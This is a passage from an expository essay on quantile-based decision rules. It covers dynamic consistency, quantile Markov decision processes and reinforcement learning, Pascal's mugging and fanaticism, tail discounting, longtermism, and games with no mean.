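Someone who can't bind herself can still predict what she will do and take that into account now. Philosophers call this sophisticated choice. In the game, she knows she will gamble if she gets the chance, so she treats the whole game as a 36% chance of 10, with a median of 0. She also refuses the trader's first offer, because she can see that she would accept the second and that the two trades together would give her a median of −1.

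This protects her from the pump, but she can't carry out the plan she likes best. Before the game, she would pay almost 5 to have the gamble removed, even though this only takes away an option.

She would also pay to avoid free information. Suppose she must choose between the 5 and the gamble without knowing whether the game has already ended. She takes the 5, so her median is 5. If someone offers to tell her first, she knows that good news would make her gamble, which would lower her median at the start to 0. An expected utility maximiser never needs to pay to avoid information that affects only her own choice, because she does at least as well by using it.

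The sophisticated person does worse only when the outcome is judged by her own rule. The mean result is 3.6 if she gambles and 3 if she takes the 5.

### Applying the quantile at every stage

De Castro and Galvao avoid the reversal by changing what the person maximises. Their recursion is

V_t = u_t + β × Q_τ[V_{t+1} | what she knows at time t],

where u_t is her utility in period t and β, between 0 and 1, is the weight she gives to the next period. She works backwards from the end, replacing each later lottery with its quantile before moving back a step. If we leave out discounting and count only the final pay-off, the game goes like this for someone who uses the median:

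- At the choice, the 5 is worth 5 and the gamble is worth 10, so she gambles.
- At the start, she therefore has a 40% chance of 0 and a 60% chance of something worth 10. The median is 10.
- The plan to take the 5 is worth only 5 at the start, so she prefers to gamble from the beginning.

De Castro and Galvao prove that preferences of this form are always dynamically consistent, so a person with such preferences never changes her mind about a plan. They conclude that nobody can use a money pump against her.

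But she no longer maximises the median of her final result, because she has chosen a plan with a median of 0 over one with a median of 5. The mean of the conditional means always equals the overall mean, but the median of the conditional medians can be very different from the overall median.

The difference grows with the number of stages. If she has to survive ten stages, each with probability 0.6, her chance of winning the 10 is about 0.6%. The recursion still gives this a value of 10, so she prefers it to a sure 9. The recursion can also undervalue a good prospect. Suppose she has a 40% chance of winning 10 and, if she fails, another 40% chance. She wins with probability 0.64, but each attempt has a median of 0, so the recursion gives the prospect a value of 0.

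Her choices therefore depend on when she learns things. She values a 36% chance of 10 at 0 if one draw settles it, but at 10 if she must win two draws, each with probability 0.6. She would pay 1 to split the draw in two, although her chance of winning stays the same and she ends up with 1 less whether she wins or loses. De Castro and Galvao's theorem doesn't rule this out, because they treat the timing of her information as fixed.

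Time consistency would be hard to keep without these drawbacks. *Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Risk Measures* (2020) cites a result that the only time-consistent risk measures are those that reapply a one-period measure at each stage.

The recursion also gives up some of the appeal of needing only a ranking of outcomes. It adds together the utilities of pay-offs from different periods, so the sizes of those utilities matter as well as their order. De Castro, Galvao and Nunes (2025), in *Dynamic economics with quantile preferences*, use this to separate a person's caution from her willingness to move spending between years. The curvature of the utility function determines both in the standard expected utility model, but in theirs τ determines her caution and the utility function determines only her willingness to move spending. They apply the model to saving and job search.

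Baruník, Sárkány and Janásek (2026), in *Managing Portfolios Across the Return Distribution*, used recursive quantiles to adjust portfolios built from eleven sources of return, such as the overall market, momentum and particular industries. On data they hadn't used to fit the policies, the τ = 0.1 policy had the lowest volatility and the highest return relative to its volatility, while the τ = 0.9 policy earned the highest average return. But in volatile markets where downside risks differed most, the τ = 0.9 policy didn't consistently raise the upper quantile it targeted.

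### Tracking the quantile level

Someone who wants the best quantile of the final total, rather than a quantile of quantiles, can still work backwards, as Li, Zhong and Brandeau (2017) showed in *Quantile Markov Decision Processes*. In a Markov decision process, a standard model of choice over time, an agent in some state takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state with known probabilities. To maximise the mean total reward, the agent only needs to know the best mean it can achieve from each state. For quantiles, Li and colleagues compute a value for every combination of state and quantile level.

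Let v_t(s, τ) be the best τ-quantile of the remaining reward that the agent can achieve from state s at time t. Suppose an action leads to state s_i with probability p_i and gives a reward r_i on the way. Then

v_t(s, τ) = max min [r_i + v_{t+1}(s_i, q_i)], subject to p₁q₁ + … + pₙqₙ ≤ τ.

The maximum is over actions and over the levels q₁ to qₙ, each between 0 and 1. The minimum is over the next states whose level is below 1.

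We can think of τ as an allowance for bad luck, which the agent divides among the possible next states. Giving a state a level of 1 means writing it off completely. In the game, the person starts with an allowance of 0.5. She gets nothing if the game ends immediately, so she writes off that possibility, which uses up its probability of 0.4. The remaining 0.1 goes to the branch in which the game continues. That branch has a probability of 0.6, so her level there is 0.1/0.6, or one sixth.

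If she reaches the choice, she should therefore act like someone who maximises the one-sixth quantile. The gamble fails with probability 0.4, so its one-sixth quantile is 0, and she takes the 5, as she wanted to at the start. If the chance of an early end had been 0.1, she would have maximised the 0.4/0.9 quantile, or about the 0.44 quantile, and gambled.

Li and colleagues use this to explain why quantile maximisers are inconsistent. To carry out the best plan, a person must become bolder or more cautious depending on what has happened, so she abandons the plan if she keeps using her original τ. They also note that a single pass of the calculation gives the best result for every starting τ, and they tried the method on the decision of when to begin HIV treatment.

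This method computes a resolute plan, so it doesn't answer the complaint that past dangers shouldn't matter. The level is a compact record of those dangers. Without such a record, an agent may be unable to act optimally, because every optimal policy may depend on what has happened so far.

The decomposition for a single quantile is exact, but the method doesn't extend easily to averages of quantiles. Researchers had used similar decompositions for expected shortfall, the average of the worst cases. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) proved that the popular one can miss the best policy however finely the levels are divided.

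### Learning without knowing the odds

The calculation above requires probabilities that an agent often has to learn from experience. *Q-learning for Quantile MDPs* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2024) gives a form of the recursion that works with samples. The agent observes a next state, draws a level u at random between 0 and 1, and looks up the best u-quantile it can achieve from that state. It repeats this and adds the immediate reward to each result. The τ-quantile of these sums is the best τ-quantile available now.

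In the game, the best quantile at the choice is 5 for levels up to 0.4 and 10 for higher levels. The game has a 40% chance of ending early, so the procedure gives 0 with probability 0.4, 5 with probability 0.24 and 10 with probability 0.36. The median is 5, as it should be. Hau and colleagues prove that their learning algorithm converges, but they don't show how much an agent loses while learning.

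Researchers measure that loss by regret, which adds up, over all the rounds an agent plays, how far its policy falls short of the best one. For a quantile objective, the shortfall is the difference between the two policies' τ-quantiles. Alipour-Vaezi, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Objectives*, studied an agent that considers all the probabilities consistent with its data and plans for the most favourable ones. With high probability, its regret is at most of order

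(2/κ)^(H+1) × H × √(SATH log(2SATH/δ)),

where S is the number of states, A the number of actions, H the number of steps in a round and T the number of rounds. The bound can fail with a probability of at most 2δ. The constant κ is a lower limit on how much probability sits exactly at the relevant quantiles.

The square root of T means that the average loss per round eventually goes to zero, but this can take an extremely long time. If κ is 0.1 and a round has ten steps, the first factor is about 200 trillion. Rewards are at most 1 per step, so the agent can't lose more than 10 in a round, and the bound is uninformative for any realistic number of rounds.

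Part of the difficulty is that a small error in a probability can make a quantile jump. The plan to take the 5 has a median of 5 if the chance of an early end is 0.49 and a median of 0 if it is 0.51. Alipour-Vaezi, Zhong and Khodadadian (2026), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Smoothed Quantile Objectives*, smooth out the jump with a buffered quantile, which averages the quantiles just below the target:

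(1/b) ∫ Q_u(X) du, for u from τ − b to τ.

With a buffer b of 0.1, the plan is worth 5 when the chance of an early end is 0.4, 2.5 when it is 0.45 and 0 when it is 0.5. A buffered quantile with a fixed b is a spectral rule that puts all its weight on a narrow band of quantile levels. The agent narrows the band as it gathers data, so that it eventually maximises the original quantile.

This removes the factor that grew exponentially with the number of steps. Apart from logarithmic factors, the regret is of order H²√(SAT)/τ, plus the regret from an initial period in which the buffer may still be too wide. That period lasts roughly e^(τ/ρ) rounds, where ρ is the smallest gap, over all policies, between τ and the probability of doing worse than the policy's τ-quantile. In the game ρ is 0.1, because the plan to take the 5 has a 40% chance of yielding less than its median, so the initial period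 lasts about 150 rounds. If ρ were 0.01, it could last about 5 × 10²¹ rounds.

Some dependence on ρ is unavoidable. The same paper includes a proof that every learning method has an expected regret of at least order (H/ρ)√(AT) on some problems. When ρ is small, an agent needs very accurate estimates to tell which side of the jump it is on.

### The cost of computing a quantile

Even an agent that knows all the probabilities can find it hard to evaluate a quantile. Alipour-Vaezi and colleagues proved in 2026 that deciding whether the τ-quantile of a total reward is at most a given number is PP-hard, so it is at least as hard as every problem in the class NP, which includes many famous problems with no known efficient solution. The result holds even with two states and one possible action, when the agent only has to evaluate a fixed policy. Buffered quantiles are equally hard to evaluate.

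Suppose a policy runs for 50 steps, each with two possible rewards. We can find the mean total by adding up 50 means, but to find the median exactly we may have to consider as many as 2⁵⁰ different totals, or about 10¹⁵. Rounding helps a great deal because it makes many totals coincide. Mirzanejad and colleagues compute the distribution of the total on a grid and bound the rounding error. They can also use this distribution to evaluate trimmed means and other rules that weight outcomes by rank.

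In their experiments, Alipour-Vaezi and colleagues also replaced their exact planner with an approximate one. An agent selling an asset receives up to ten offers and can't return to one it has rejected. The first offer is always 5, and each later one is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 24. The policies the paper shows after 2,000 practice rounds would accept a first offer only if it were at least 14 for τ = 0.1, at least 22 for τ = 0.5, and 24 for τ = 0.9.

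With rewards scaled so that the best offer is worth 1, the quantile agent's total shortfall in the median was 1.15, against 9.13 for UCBVI, a similar method that maximises the mean. UCBVI did better on the mean, with a total shortfall of 15.7, compared with 229 for the quantile agent when it aimed for τ = 0.1.

The approximate planner works backwards and, in each state, picks the action with the best buffered quantile at the original τ. So it plans around its later choices instead of carrying out a resolute plan. In this problem, a seller who knows the true odds and picks the action with the best median at every step gets a median final price of 22. If she decided at the start to hold out for 23 or 24 until the last offer, she would succeed with probability 1 − (23/25)⁹, or about 53%, so her median would be 23. The reference value for measuring the shortfalls came from a calculation with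 similar shortcuts, so a small shortfall doesn't prove that the agent found the best possible median.

Alipour-vaezi and Khodadadian (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Buffered Quantile Objectives*, replaced the explicit planner with neural networks that learn quantiles directly from experience. The agent also tracks the reward it has collected so far, as a rough substitute for its full history. They note that choosing actions this way doesn't guarantee the best quantile of the total. On the asset problem with τ = 0.9, the agent's total shortfall was 92.8, better than two standard methods, PPO (173.5) and TRPO (221.4), but much worse than the earlier planner (0.79). Some of the learned policies rejected positive final offers, although no more offers would follow.

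The neural agent also played FrozenLake, a game in which it crosses slippery ice and gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for falling into a hole or running out of time. The median reward is 1 once the agent succeeds more than half the time, so improving further doesn't raise it. Over 5,000 rounds with τ = 0.5, the total shortfall was 400 for the neural agent, about 3,313 for PPO and 5,000 for TRPO, which almost never reached the goal. With τ = 0.1, every method had a shortfall of zero, because a policy's 0.1-quantile stays at 0 until it succeeds more than 90% of the time, and neither the learners nor the reference policy did.

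## Do these rules resist tiny probabilities of enormous pay-offs?

Armstrong and Houshalter wanted rules under which nobody would have to pay Pascal's mugger. In *Planning for Pascal’s Mugging*, Russell (2022) continues Bostrom's dialogue with numbers we can use to test their rules. The mugger offers Pascal 10¹⁸ days of happy life for his wallet, which is worth as much to Pascal as one such day. Pascal thinks the mugger will keep his word with probability 10⁻¹⁶. The offer has an expected value of 100 days, so he accepts.

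For each rule, the table gives the probability above which a person following it would pay. The last column shows whether a larger promised pay-off would lower that probability.

| Rule | Pays above | Does a larger promise lower it? |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 10⁻¹⁸ | yes |
| Expectile, β = 1 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ | yes |
| Rank-dependent utility, r(p) = p² | 10⁻⁹ | yes |
| Expected utility, capped at a million days | 10⁻⁶ | no |
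| Mean of quantiles, n = 100 | 0.01 | no |
| Trimmed mean, 1% from each end | 0.01 | no |
| Huber's estimator, cap of 50 | 0.02 | no |
| Median | 0.5 | no |

Fanaticism is the view that we should give up any sure good for a tiny probability of a good that is large enough. If the value of outcomes has no upper limit, the first three rules are fanatical. Someone who uses r(p) = p² turns down Pascal's offer, but would accept it if the mugger promised more than 10³² days.

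Armstrong said that a median maximiser refuses to pay as long as there aren't too many muggers. If each offer has a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of being genuine, she would need to expect about 7 quadrillion independent offers before a policy of paying them all raised her median. Even that number is too low, because the offers aren't independent and all of them are false if nobody has magic powers.

### Changing the utilities or the probabilities

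There are two well-known ways to refuse the mugger while still maximising expected utility. One is to deny that utility can grow without limit. If the best possible outcome is worth only a million wallets to Pascal, no promise with a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of being kept is worth handing over his wallet. There is also a reason to accept such a limit that has nothing to do with muggers. *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen 2022) notes that the standard axioms imply bounded utility, at least once lotteries can have infinitely many outcomes.

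Bounds can distort more ordinary choices, however. Beckstead and Thomas (2020), in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, consider someone for whom 10¹⁰ years of happy life is already very close to the upper limit. She has to choose between two lotteries that depend on a fair coin:

| Lottery | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10¹⁰ years of happy life | 1 hour of misery |
| B | 10⁸⁰ years of happy life | 2 hours of misery |

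She chooses A, because one hour of misery matters more to her than all the extra years. No tiny probabilities are involved.

Bounded utility also makes choices depend on events that nobody can affect. Suppose a person's utility for a total value of x is x/(x + 100), which never reaches 1. If the world has contained no value so far, she prefers adding 10 for certain to a 53% chance of adding 20, but she prefers the gamble if ancient civilisations had already produced a value of 1,000. Wilkinson (2022) argues in *In defence of fanaticism* that this dependence on remote events, including those in ancient Egypt, is one reason to accept fanaticism. Kosonen adds that if we sum people's well-being and then bound the total, we will sometimes recommend a lottery that is better for nobody and worse for some.

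The alternative is to keep the utilities unchanged and say that Pascal has the wrong probabilities. A liar can name any number, so the more a mugger promises, the less we should believe him. Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* includes this reply. If the probability that the mugger delivers N days is 1/(1,000 × N), every offer has an expected value of 0.001 days, which is too little for Pascal to hand over his wallet.

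It is sensible to think that a mugger is less likely to keep a larger promise, but this protects Pascal only if the probability falls at least as fast as the promise grows, however large the promise gets. If it falls exactly in proportion, a modest amount of evidence can still make it worthwhile to pay. Evidence that makes the mugger 2,000 times as likely to be honest raises the value of every offer to about two days, so Pascal should then pay for a promise of any size.

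Russell asks whether it helps Pascal to allow for his own mistakes about probabilities. Suppose there are two equally common kinds of mugger, who keep their word with probabilities of 10⁻¹⁶ and 10⁻²⁰, and Pascal cannot tell them apart, so he guesses at random. The true average probability is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷. Each mugger hears Pascal's guess and promises enough to make the offer look worth 50% more than the wallet.

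- If Pascal guesses 10⁻¹⁶, the mugger promises 1.5 × 10¹⁶ days. The offer is really worth about 0.75 days, so Pascal should plan to refuse.
- If he guesses 10⁻²⁰, the mugger promises 1.5 × 10²⁰ days. The offer is really worth about 7,500 days, so he should plan to accept.

Pascal should therefore pay only the muggers who look least trustworthy. Russell's more realistic models also account for the fact that estimates equally likely to be ten times too high or ten times too low are too high on average. But the correction is always finite, so some promises are still large enough to accept.

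Neither shrinking probabilities nor correcting for error helps when Pascal knows the odds. In a dialogue by Kosonen, Satan offers every fifty years to toss a biased coin. If it ever lands heads, he will create a vast number of happy planets. Each time it lands tails, everyone on Earth suffers for the next fifty years. The chance of at least one head in 20 million tosses is one in a googolplex (1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros). Pascal maximises expected utility and his utility is unbounded, so he accepts every time. He could refuse if his utility were bounded, or if he followed any rule in the bottom half of the mugging table.

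### Dropping improbable outcomes

Many people would say that we should ignore chances this small. In the most direct version, called naive discounting, a person picks a threshold, ignores every outcome less likely than that, and maximises expected utility over the rest. In the interview *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, Kosonen lists some suggested thresholds. Buffon chose 1 in 10,000 because it was the probability that a 56-year-old man would die on a given day, a chance that reasonable people ignore. Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768 for a similar reason. Bradley Monton, a recent defender of the idea, suggests 1 in 2 quadrillion and thinks people can reasonably differ on the threshold. All three thresholds rule out paying when the probability is 10⁻¹⁶, but someone with Monton's threshold would pay if Pascal's probability were 10⁻¹².

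A more serious problem is that the result depends on how finely we divide outcomes. Suppose a raffle has a 1 in 1,000 chance of paying for a village's new well, and we ignore any outcome with a probability below 1 in 10,000. We would then take the well into account. But if twenty different tickets would win it, and we treat a win with each ticket as a separate outcome, each outcome has a probability of 1 in 20,000 and we would ignore the well.

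We could group outcomes with the same utility, but Kosonen points out that this doesn't fully solve the problem. If each extra second of life adds a little utility, almost every outcome will still have a different utility. A dart thrown at a board may have zero probability of hitting any particular point, but we can't ignore every point it might hit. Naive discounting also violates strict dominance, because it treats a tiny chance of a prize as no better than nothing.

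Under tail discounting, a person ranks the outcomes from worst to best and ignores both ends, up to a fixed probability. This avoids the problem of dividing outcomes, since splitting one into twenty parts leaves them all at the same rank and doesn't change the result. *Against Anti-Fanaticism* (Tarsney 2023) describes two versions, which amount to the trimmed mean and the winsorised mean if the person choosing goes by mean value. Philosophers usually have very small cuts in mind, such as 0.01%. Beckstead and Thomas also use the tails to break ties, which restores strict dominance.

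They still find the results near the threshold strange. If the threshold is 0.001% and value has no upper limit, someone who discounts tails would give up any sure good for a 0.0011% chance of a large enough prize. That is hardly less reckless than accepting a 0.001% chance. She would also prefer improving one life with a probability just above the threshold to improving 10⁸⁰ lives with a probability just below it. Kosonen's main objection is that tail discounting violates independence, so a trader can pump money from people who use it, as from a median maximiser.

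### The devil's tickets

Beckstead and Thomas argue that every way of treating small probabilities has a serious drawback. In their example, a dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives her 10 years with probability 0.999. He then keeps offering swaps, each time multiplying the years by 10 and the probability by 0.999. Each swap seems clearly worthwhile, but after 50,000 swaps her chance of getting any extra years is less than 1 in 10²¹, and she dies shortly afterwards.

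They show that any theory must have at least one of these properties:

- Recklessness: for any finite pay-off and any probability above zero, there is a larger finite pay-off that is better to have with that probability than the first is to have for certain.
- Timidity: for any percentage, however small, there is a pay-off at some probability that is no worse than any other finite pay-off, however large, at a probability lower by that percentage.
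- Non-transitivity: the relation "better than" is not transitive.

The proof follows the devil's offers. If a theory isn't timid, there is some small percentage by which we can always reduce the probability and still get a better lottery, as long as we increase the pay-off enough. We can repeat this until the probability is as low as we like. If the theory is transitive, the last lottery is better than the first, which makes the theory reckless.

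The rules in the next table are all transitive, and they differ in when they tell her to stop.

| Rule | Last swap she accepts | What her ticket then gives |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility, u = x/(x + 100) | 5th | 100,000 years with probability 0.995 |
| Median | 692nd | 10⁶⁹² years with probability 0.5004 |
| Trimmed mean, 1% from each end | 4,602nd | 10⁴⁶⁰² years with probability 0.01001 |
| Mean | 50,000th | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years with probability below 10⁻²¹ |

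The first three rules are timid. A median maximiser refuses the 693rd swap even if the devil multiplies the years by a trillion instead of by 10. But someone who trims 1% from each end has already given up a sure year of life for a gamble with a 99% chance of dying right away, which few people would call timid in the ordinary sense.

Beckstead and Thomas reply to the defence of timidity that even a slightly lower chance of something enormous is a serious loss. They describe a series of changes to a lottery, none of which reduces any pay-off by much. The lottery starts as a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. The first change makes a win save 10,000 lives, except in 1% of wins, which save 999. The second raises the 10,000 to 100,000 and lowers the 999 to 998. After 1,000 such changes, the lottery gives a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ lives and otherwise saves nobody. Anyone who finds each change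 an improvement must accept a slightly lower probability in exchange for a much larger prize. A median maximiser is indifferent between all these lotteries, because the median number of lives saved is always zero.

Recklessness is no easier to accept because, given weak further assumptions, a reckless person must prefer any chance, however small, of an infinite good to any finite good for certain. Beckstead and Thomas don't argue for any of the three options, though they say they aren't inclined to give up transitivity.

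### Small changes to middling probabilities

Nearly all of these examples concern probabilities close to zero. Tarsney argues that we should worry just as much about small changes to probabilities in the middle of the range. Someone deciding whether to vote usually thinks her candidate could win without her vote. The candidate might have about an even chance, which her vote would raise very slightly. Efforts to prevent human extinction are similar, since neither extinction nor survival is certain.

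Suppose she must choose between two options. The first gives her a sure amount, g, plus a 49.9% chance of 1,000. The second gives her only a 50.1% chance of 1,000. How large can g be before she stops choosing the second?

| Rule | Gives up g if it is below |
|---|---|
| Expected utility, u = x/(x + 100) | 0.36 |
| Mean | 2 |
| Trimmed mean, 1% from each end | 2.04 |
| Mean of quartiles | 333 |
| Huber's estimator, cap of 50 | 900 |
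| Median | 1,000 |

The median of the first option is g and the median of the second is 1,000, so a median maximiser would give up any g below 1,000 to raise her chance of the prize by 0.2 percentage points. If the prize were a million and the probabilities were 49.9999% and 50.0001%, she would give up any g below a million. In both cases a mean maximiser would give up g only if it were below 2, so by this test the median is far more fanatical than the mean.

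The median also has the opposite fault, because it can ignore large risks. In Mennen's button example, a median maximiser with no other decisions to make would accept a 49% chance of death for $5.

A spectral rule values a lottery by a weighted average of its quantiles, so we can find its limit on g directly. At levels between 0.499 and 0.501, the second option's quantile is 1,000 and the first option's is g. At every other level, the first option's quantile is higher by g. The limit is therefore 1,000 times the weight that the rule gives to the 0.499–0.501 band, which is 0.2% for the mean and 100% for the median.

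Trimming removes the weight from the ends and spreads it over the rest, so the 1% trimmed mean has a slightly higher limit than the mean. The mean of quantiles can also be erratic here. With n = 100, one cut point falls in the band and the limit is 10.1, but with n = 101 none does, so she won't give up anything.

The weights in a spectral rule must sum to one, so a rule that gives some bands less weight than the mean does must give others more. A person who uses such a rule to give less weight to tiny probabilities at the ends will therefore overvalue small changes elsewhere, at least by the standard of the mean.

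Bounded utility has a similar problem, although it does well in the table. Take the same utility function, x/(x + 100), and suppose a person already has a 99.8% chance of a million and otherwise gets nothing. She can either add a sure g to both outcomes or raise her chance of the million to 100%. If she maximizes the mean, she gives up g when it is below 2,000. If she maximizes her bounded utility, she gives it up when it is below about 44,700, because the extra money would almost certainly come on top of a million, where it adds very little utility. Tarsney points out that someone with bounded utility who thinks humanity will probably survive and have a wonderful future may likewise prefer a tiny further reduction in the risk of extinction to a certain benefit such as saving a life.

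### Tarsney's impossibility result

Ideally, an opponent of fanaticism would avoid all of these choices. For some improvement and some small probability, she would always prefer making every outcome better by that improvement to moving that much probability from a worse outcome to a better one. This would hold whatever the starting probabilities were and however far apart the two outcomes were. Tarsney calls the claim that rationality requires this general anti-fanaticism, and proves that it conflicts with three principles:

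- Acyclicity: if she prefers each lottery in a series to the one before it, she doesn't prefer the first to the last.
- Minimal dominance: she prefers a better outcome for certain to a worse outcome for certain.
- No best or worst outcome: for every outcome, there is a better one and a worse one.

To see why, suppose the improvement is 1 and the small probability is 25%, which is far too large to be realistic but keeps the example short. There are four equally likely states.

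| Lottery | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P₀ | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| P₁ | 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 4.75 | 6 |
| P₂ | 2 | 2 | 7 | 7 | 4.5 | 2 |
| P₃ | 3 | 3 | 3 | 8 | 4.25 | 3 |
| P₄ | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Each new row adds 1 to every state and then lowers a different state by 5. The lowered state has a probability of only 25%, so the opponent of fanaticism prefers each new row to the one before it: P₁ to P₀, P₂ to P₁, P₃ to P₂ and P₄ to P₃. But P₀ gives her 5 for certain and P₄ gives her 4 for certain, so by minimal dominance she also prefers P₀ to P₄, which makes her preferences circular. If she ignores only shifts of 1 in 1,000 or less, the same argument needs 1,000 states and takes her from a sure 1,001 to a sure 1,000.

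Anyone who ranks lotteries by giving each a single number avoids the circle, because numbers can't keep rising and end up lower than they started, but must reject at least one of the steps. Someone who uses the mean rejects all four. A median maximiser rejects only the step from P₁ to P₂, where the probability of a low outcome reaches a half. No choice of quantile, weights or trimming can satisfy general anti-fanaticism without giving up one of the three principles.

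One can escape by capping utility outright, as in the mugging table, but then a person must be indifferent between a million happy days and two million, which violates minimal dominance. Tarsney also constructs a rule that accepts the circle, which he calls quantile discounting. It compares the quantiles of two lotteries level by level. If one lottery has the higher quantile over only a very small range of levels, and the other has the higher quantile over a large enough range, the second wins, however big the differences are. With a threshold of 1%, a person following this rule always keeps g, since the better chance of 1,000 raises the quantile over only 0.2% of the levels.

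Tarsney thinks this is the most natural way to oppose fanaticism thoroughly. Its circles of preference can also be extremely long. Someone who ignores only differences in probability below 10⁻¹⁵ can avoid any circle shorter than 10¹⁵ steps, so a trader would find it hard to exploit her. Tarsney still considers a circle a very serious drawback and rejects general anti-fanaticism.

This doesn't make fanaticism correct. If we strengthen acyclicity to transitivity and add completeness, a person must sometimes prefer a small shift in probability to a sure improvement. But this form of fanaticism is so weak that people with bounded utility satisfy it too. Tarsney is also inclined to reject completeness, and recommends that people who dislike fanaticism have incomplete preferences that are neither fanatical nor anti-fanatical.

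In his example, she at first prefers P₀ to P₄ and has no preference between any other two rows of the table. Whenever she chooses one lottery over another, she commits herself to ranking it at least as high from then on. She can trade P₀ for P₁, P₁ for P₂ and P₂ for P₃. By then she is committed to ranking P₃ at least as high as P₀, which she prefers to P₄, so she refuses to trade P₃ for P₄.

With a realistic number of states, she could act like a thorough opponent of fanaticism for a very long time without ever completing the circle. But her later preferences would depend on which offers happened to come first. Someone facing a single hard choice also gets no advice except that either option is permissible.

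### Extinction and the asteroid

Small probabilities matter a great deal to longtermism, the view that our effects on the far future matter most. Kosonen (2023) argues in *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future* that people who ignore tiny probabilities can't reject longtermism.

The simplest reason to reject it is that extinction is too unlikely to worry about. Kosonen replies that many estimates, including Toby Ord's one in six for all existential risks over the next century, are far above any reasonable threshold for ignoring a risk. Naive discounting gives no clear answer, because we can always divide a risk into hourly chances of catastrophe that are each small enough to ignore.

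Tail discounting probably wouldn't lead us to ignore extinction even if it were very unlikely, because it drops only the very best and very worst outcomes. If there is a large enough chance of something worse, such as a future with more suffering than happiness, extinction isn't in the tail. But someone who uses tail discounting and thinks that nothing worse is at all likely would ignore a risk of extinction below her threshold.

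The future may be large enough to matter even if we ignore unlikely possibilities such as space settlement. The forum post *Summary* reports Kosonen's figures for a $10,000 donation, which would either save 2.5 lives through the Against Malaria Foundation or reduce the chance that AI causes extinction this century by 1 in 10 billion. If humanity survives for 87,000 years with a population of 11 billion, about 12 trillion people will live in that time, so the reduction in risk would save about 1,200 lives in expectation.

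Kosonen thinks the strongest argument is the third, that one person's chance of making a difference is too small to count. Someone could ignore the unlikely states of the world in which her action matters, but if everyone did so, the results could be terrible. Suppose an asteroid will destroy the Earth unless it is deflected, and a billion people can each fire a missile, at a small cost, with an independent one-in-a-billion chance of deflecting it. Humanity has a 63% chance of surviving if they all fire, but nobody will fire if they all ignore their own tiny chances.

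Under tail discounting, the answer depends on what the others do. With a threshold of 1%, the first ten million or so missiles add no value, because the chance of survival stays within the best 1% of the distribution. After that, each extra missile adds slightly more value than it would under the mean. So people might all fire or all stay at home, depending on what they expect of one another.

Kosonen suggests that we consider the chance that the group makes a difference. A commenter on *Summary* objected that a person who cares only about outcomes has no reason to do this, since she can't choose what everyone else does. That seems right for someone acting alone. But Kosonen argues that longtermists needn't worry either way. If the group's chance counts, it isn't negligible, and if it doesn't count, the asteroid case is a strong reason not to ignore unlikely states.

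### Rounding down for lack of evidence

Rethink Priorities distinguishes the known odds of a lottery from a person's uncertainty about how the world works. If a wheel has a known one-in-a-billion chance of stopping at a given point, it is hard to explain why we should treat that chance as zero. Any threshold for ignoring small chances seems arbitrary, since there is no obvious reason why the principles of choice should change there. With such a threshold, we would also ignore important outcomes, and we couldn't choose sensibly between two missiles whose chances of working both fell below it, even if one were twice as likely to work.

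A person's evidence about whether a mugger is honest is too coarse to tell a probability of one in a billion from one in two billion. Suppose the mugger offers her a billion dollars, and she might later meet a second mugger who will offer two billion if she still has her wallet. Whether she should pay the first depends on which of two tiny probabilities is larger, and she can't tell. Rethink Priorities concludes that she may treat both as zero. The cut-off for ignoring a probability is then less arbitrary, because it depends on how precise her evidence is, and she can still accept expected utility as the right standard when she knows the odds.

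The asteroid is a problem for this view too. Suppose she knows only that a missile's chance of working lies between zero and 1 in 900 million. Rounding that down to zero seems reckless. Rethink Priorities replies that she may act on any probability in the range, and should choose a high one because wasting a missile is much less bad than losing the Earth. But the mugger can make the same argument, since losing a wallet is much less bad than missing 10¹⁸ days of happy life. To refuse him, she has to add that other remote possibilities count against handing over her wallet, such as a second mugger with a better offer. That is plausible, but it relies on her judgement of the particular case rather than a general rule about small probabilities.

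Rethink Priorities notes that we can round middling probabilities for the same reason, treating 0.50001 as 0.5, for example. This deals with Tarsney's case in a way that trimming doesn't. If her evidence can't distinguish 49.9% from 50.1%, she keeps g. But his theorem still applies to the method she uses:

- If she ignores every difference below a certain size, wherever it occurs, her preferences can go round in a circle.
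- If she rounds each probability to the nearest percentage point, they can't, but some small differences become larger. She rounds 49.4% to 49% and 49.6% to 50%, so she would give up anything below 10 for a shift that is worth only 2 under the mean.

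## What can be said when a distribution has no mean?

A tiny probability of an enormous pay-off can dominate a lottery's mean. If a lottery has infinitely many such pay-offs, each larger and less likely than the last, it may have no usable mean, even though every pay-off is finite.

In the St Petersburg game, which Nicolas Bernoulli described in 1713, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If the first head comes on toss k, the player gets 2ᵏ, so she has a 1/2 chance of 2, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8, and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the mean, so the mean is infinite.

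Someone who ranks gambles by their means has to treat those with infinite means as equally good, even when one is clearly better. The Petrograd game always pays 1 more than the St Petersburg game, but both have infinite means. So does a ticket that gives a one-in-a-million chance of playing the St Petersburg game and otherwise pays nothing. If the pay-offs are money, a utility function that flattens out can make the expected utility finite, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, this doesn't help if the pay-offs are already in units of utility.

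A mean can also be undefined. Harris Nover and Alan Hájek gave the best-known example, the Pasadena game, in *Vexing expectations* (2004). It uses the same coin, but the player receives 2ᵏ/k if k is odd and pays 2ᵏ/k if k is even. If we add up the terms of the mean in order of tosses, we get

1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + … = log 2, or about 0.69.

If we take two gains for every loss, we get

1 + 1/3 − 1/2 + 1/5 + 1/7 − 1/4 + …, or about 1.04.

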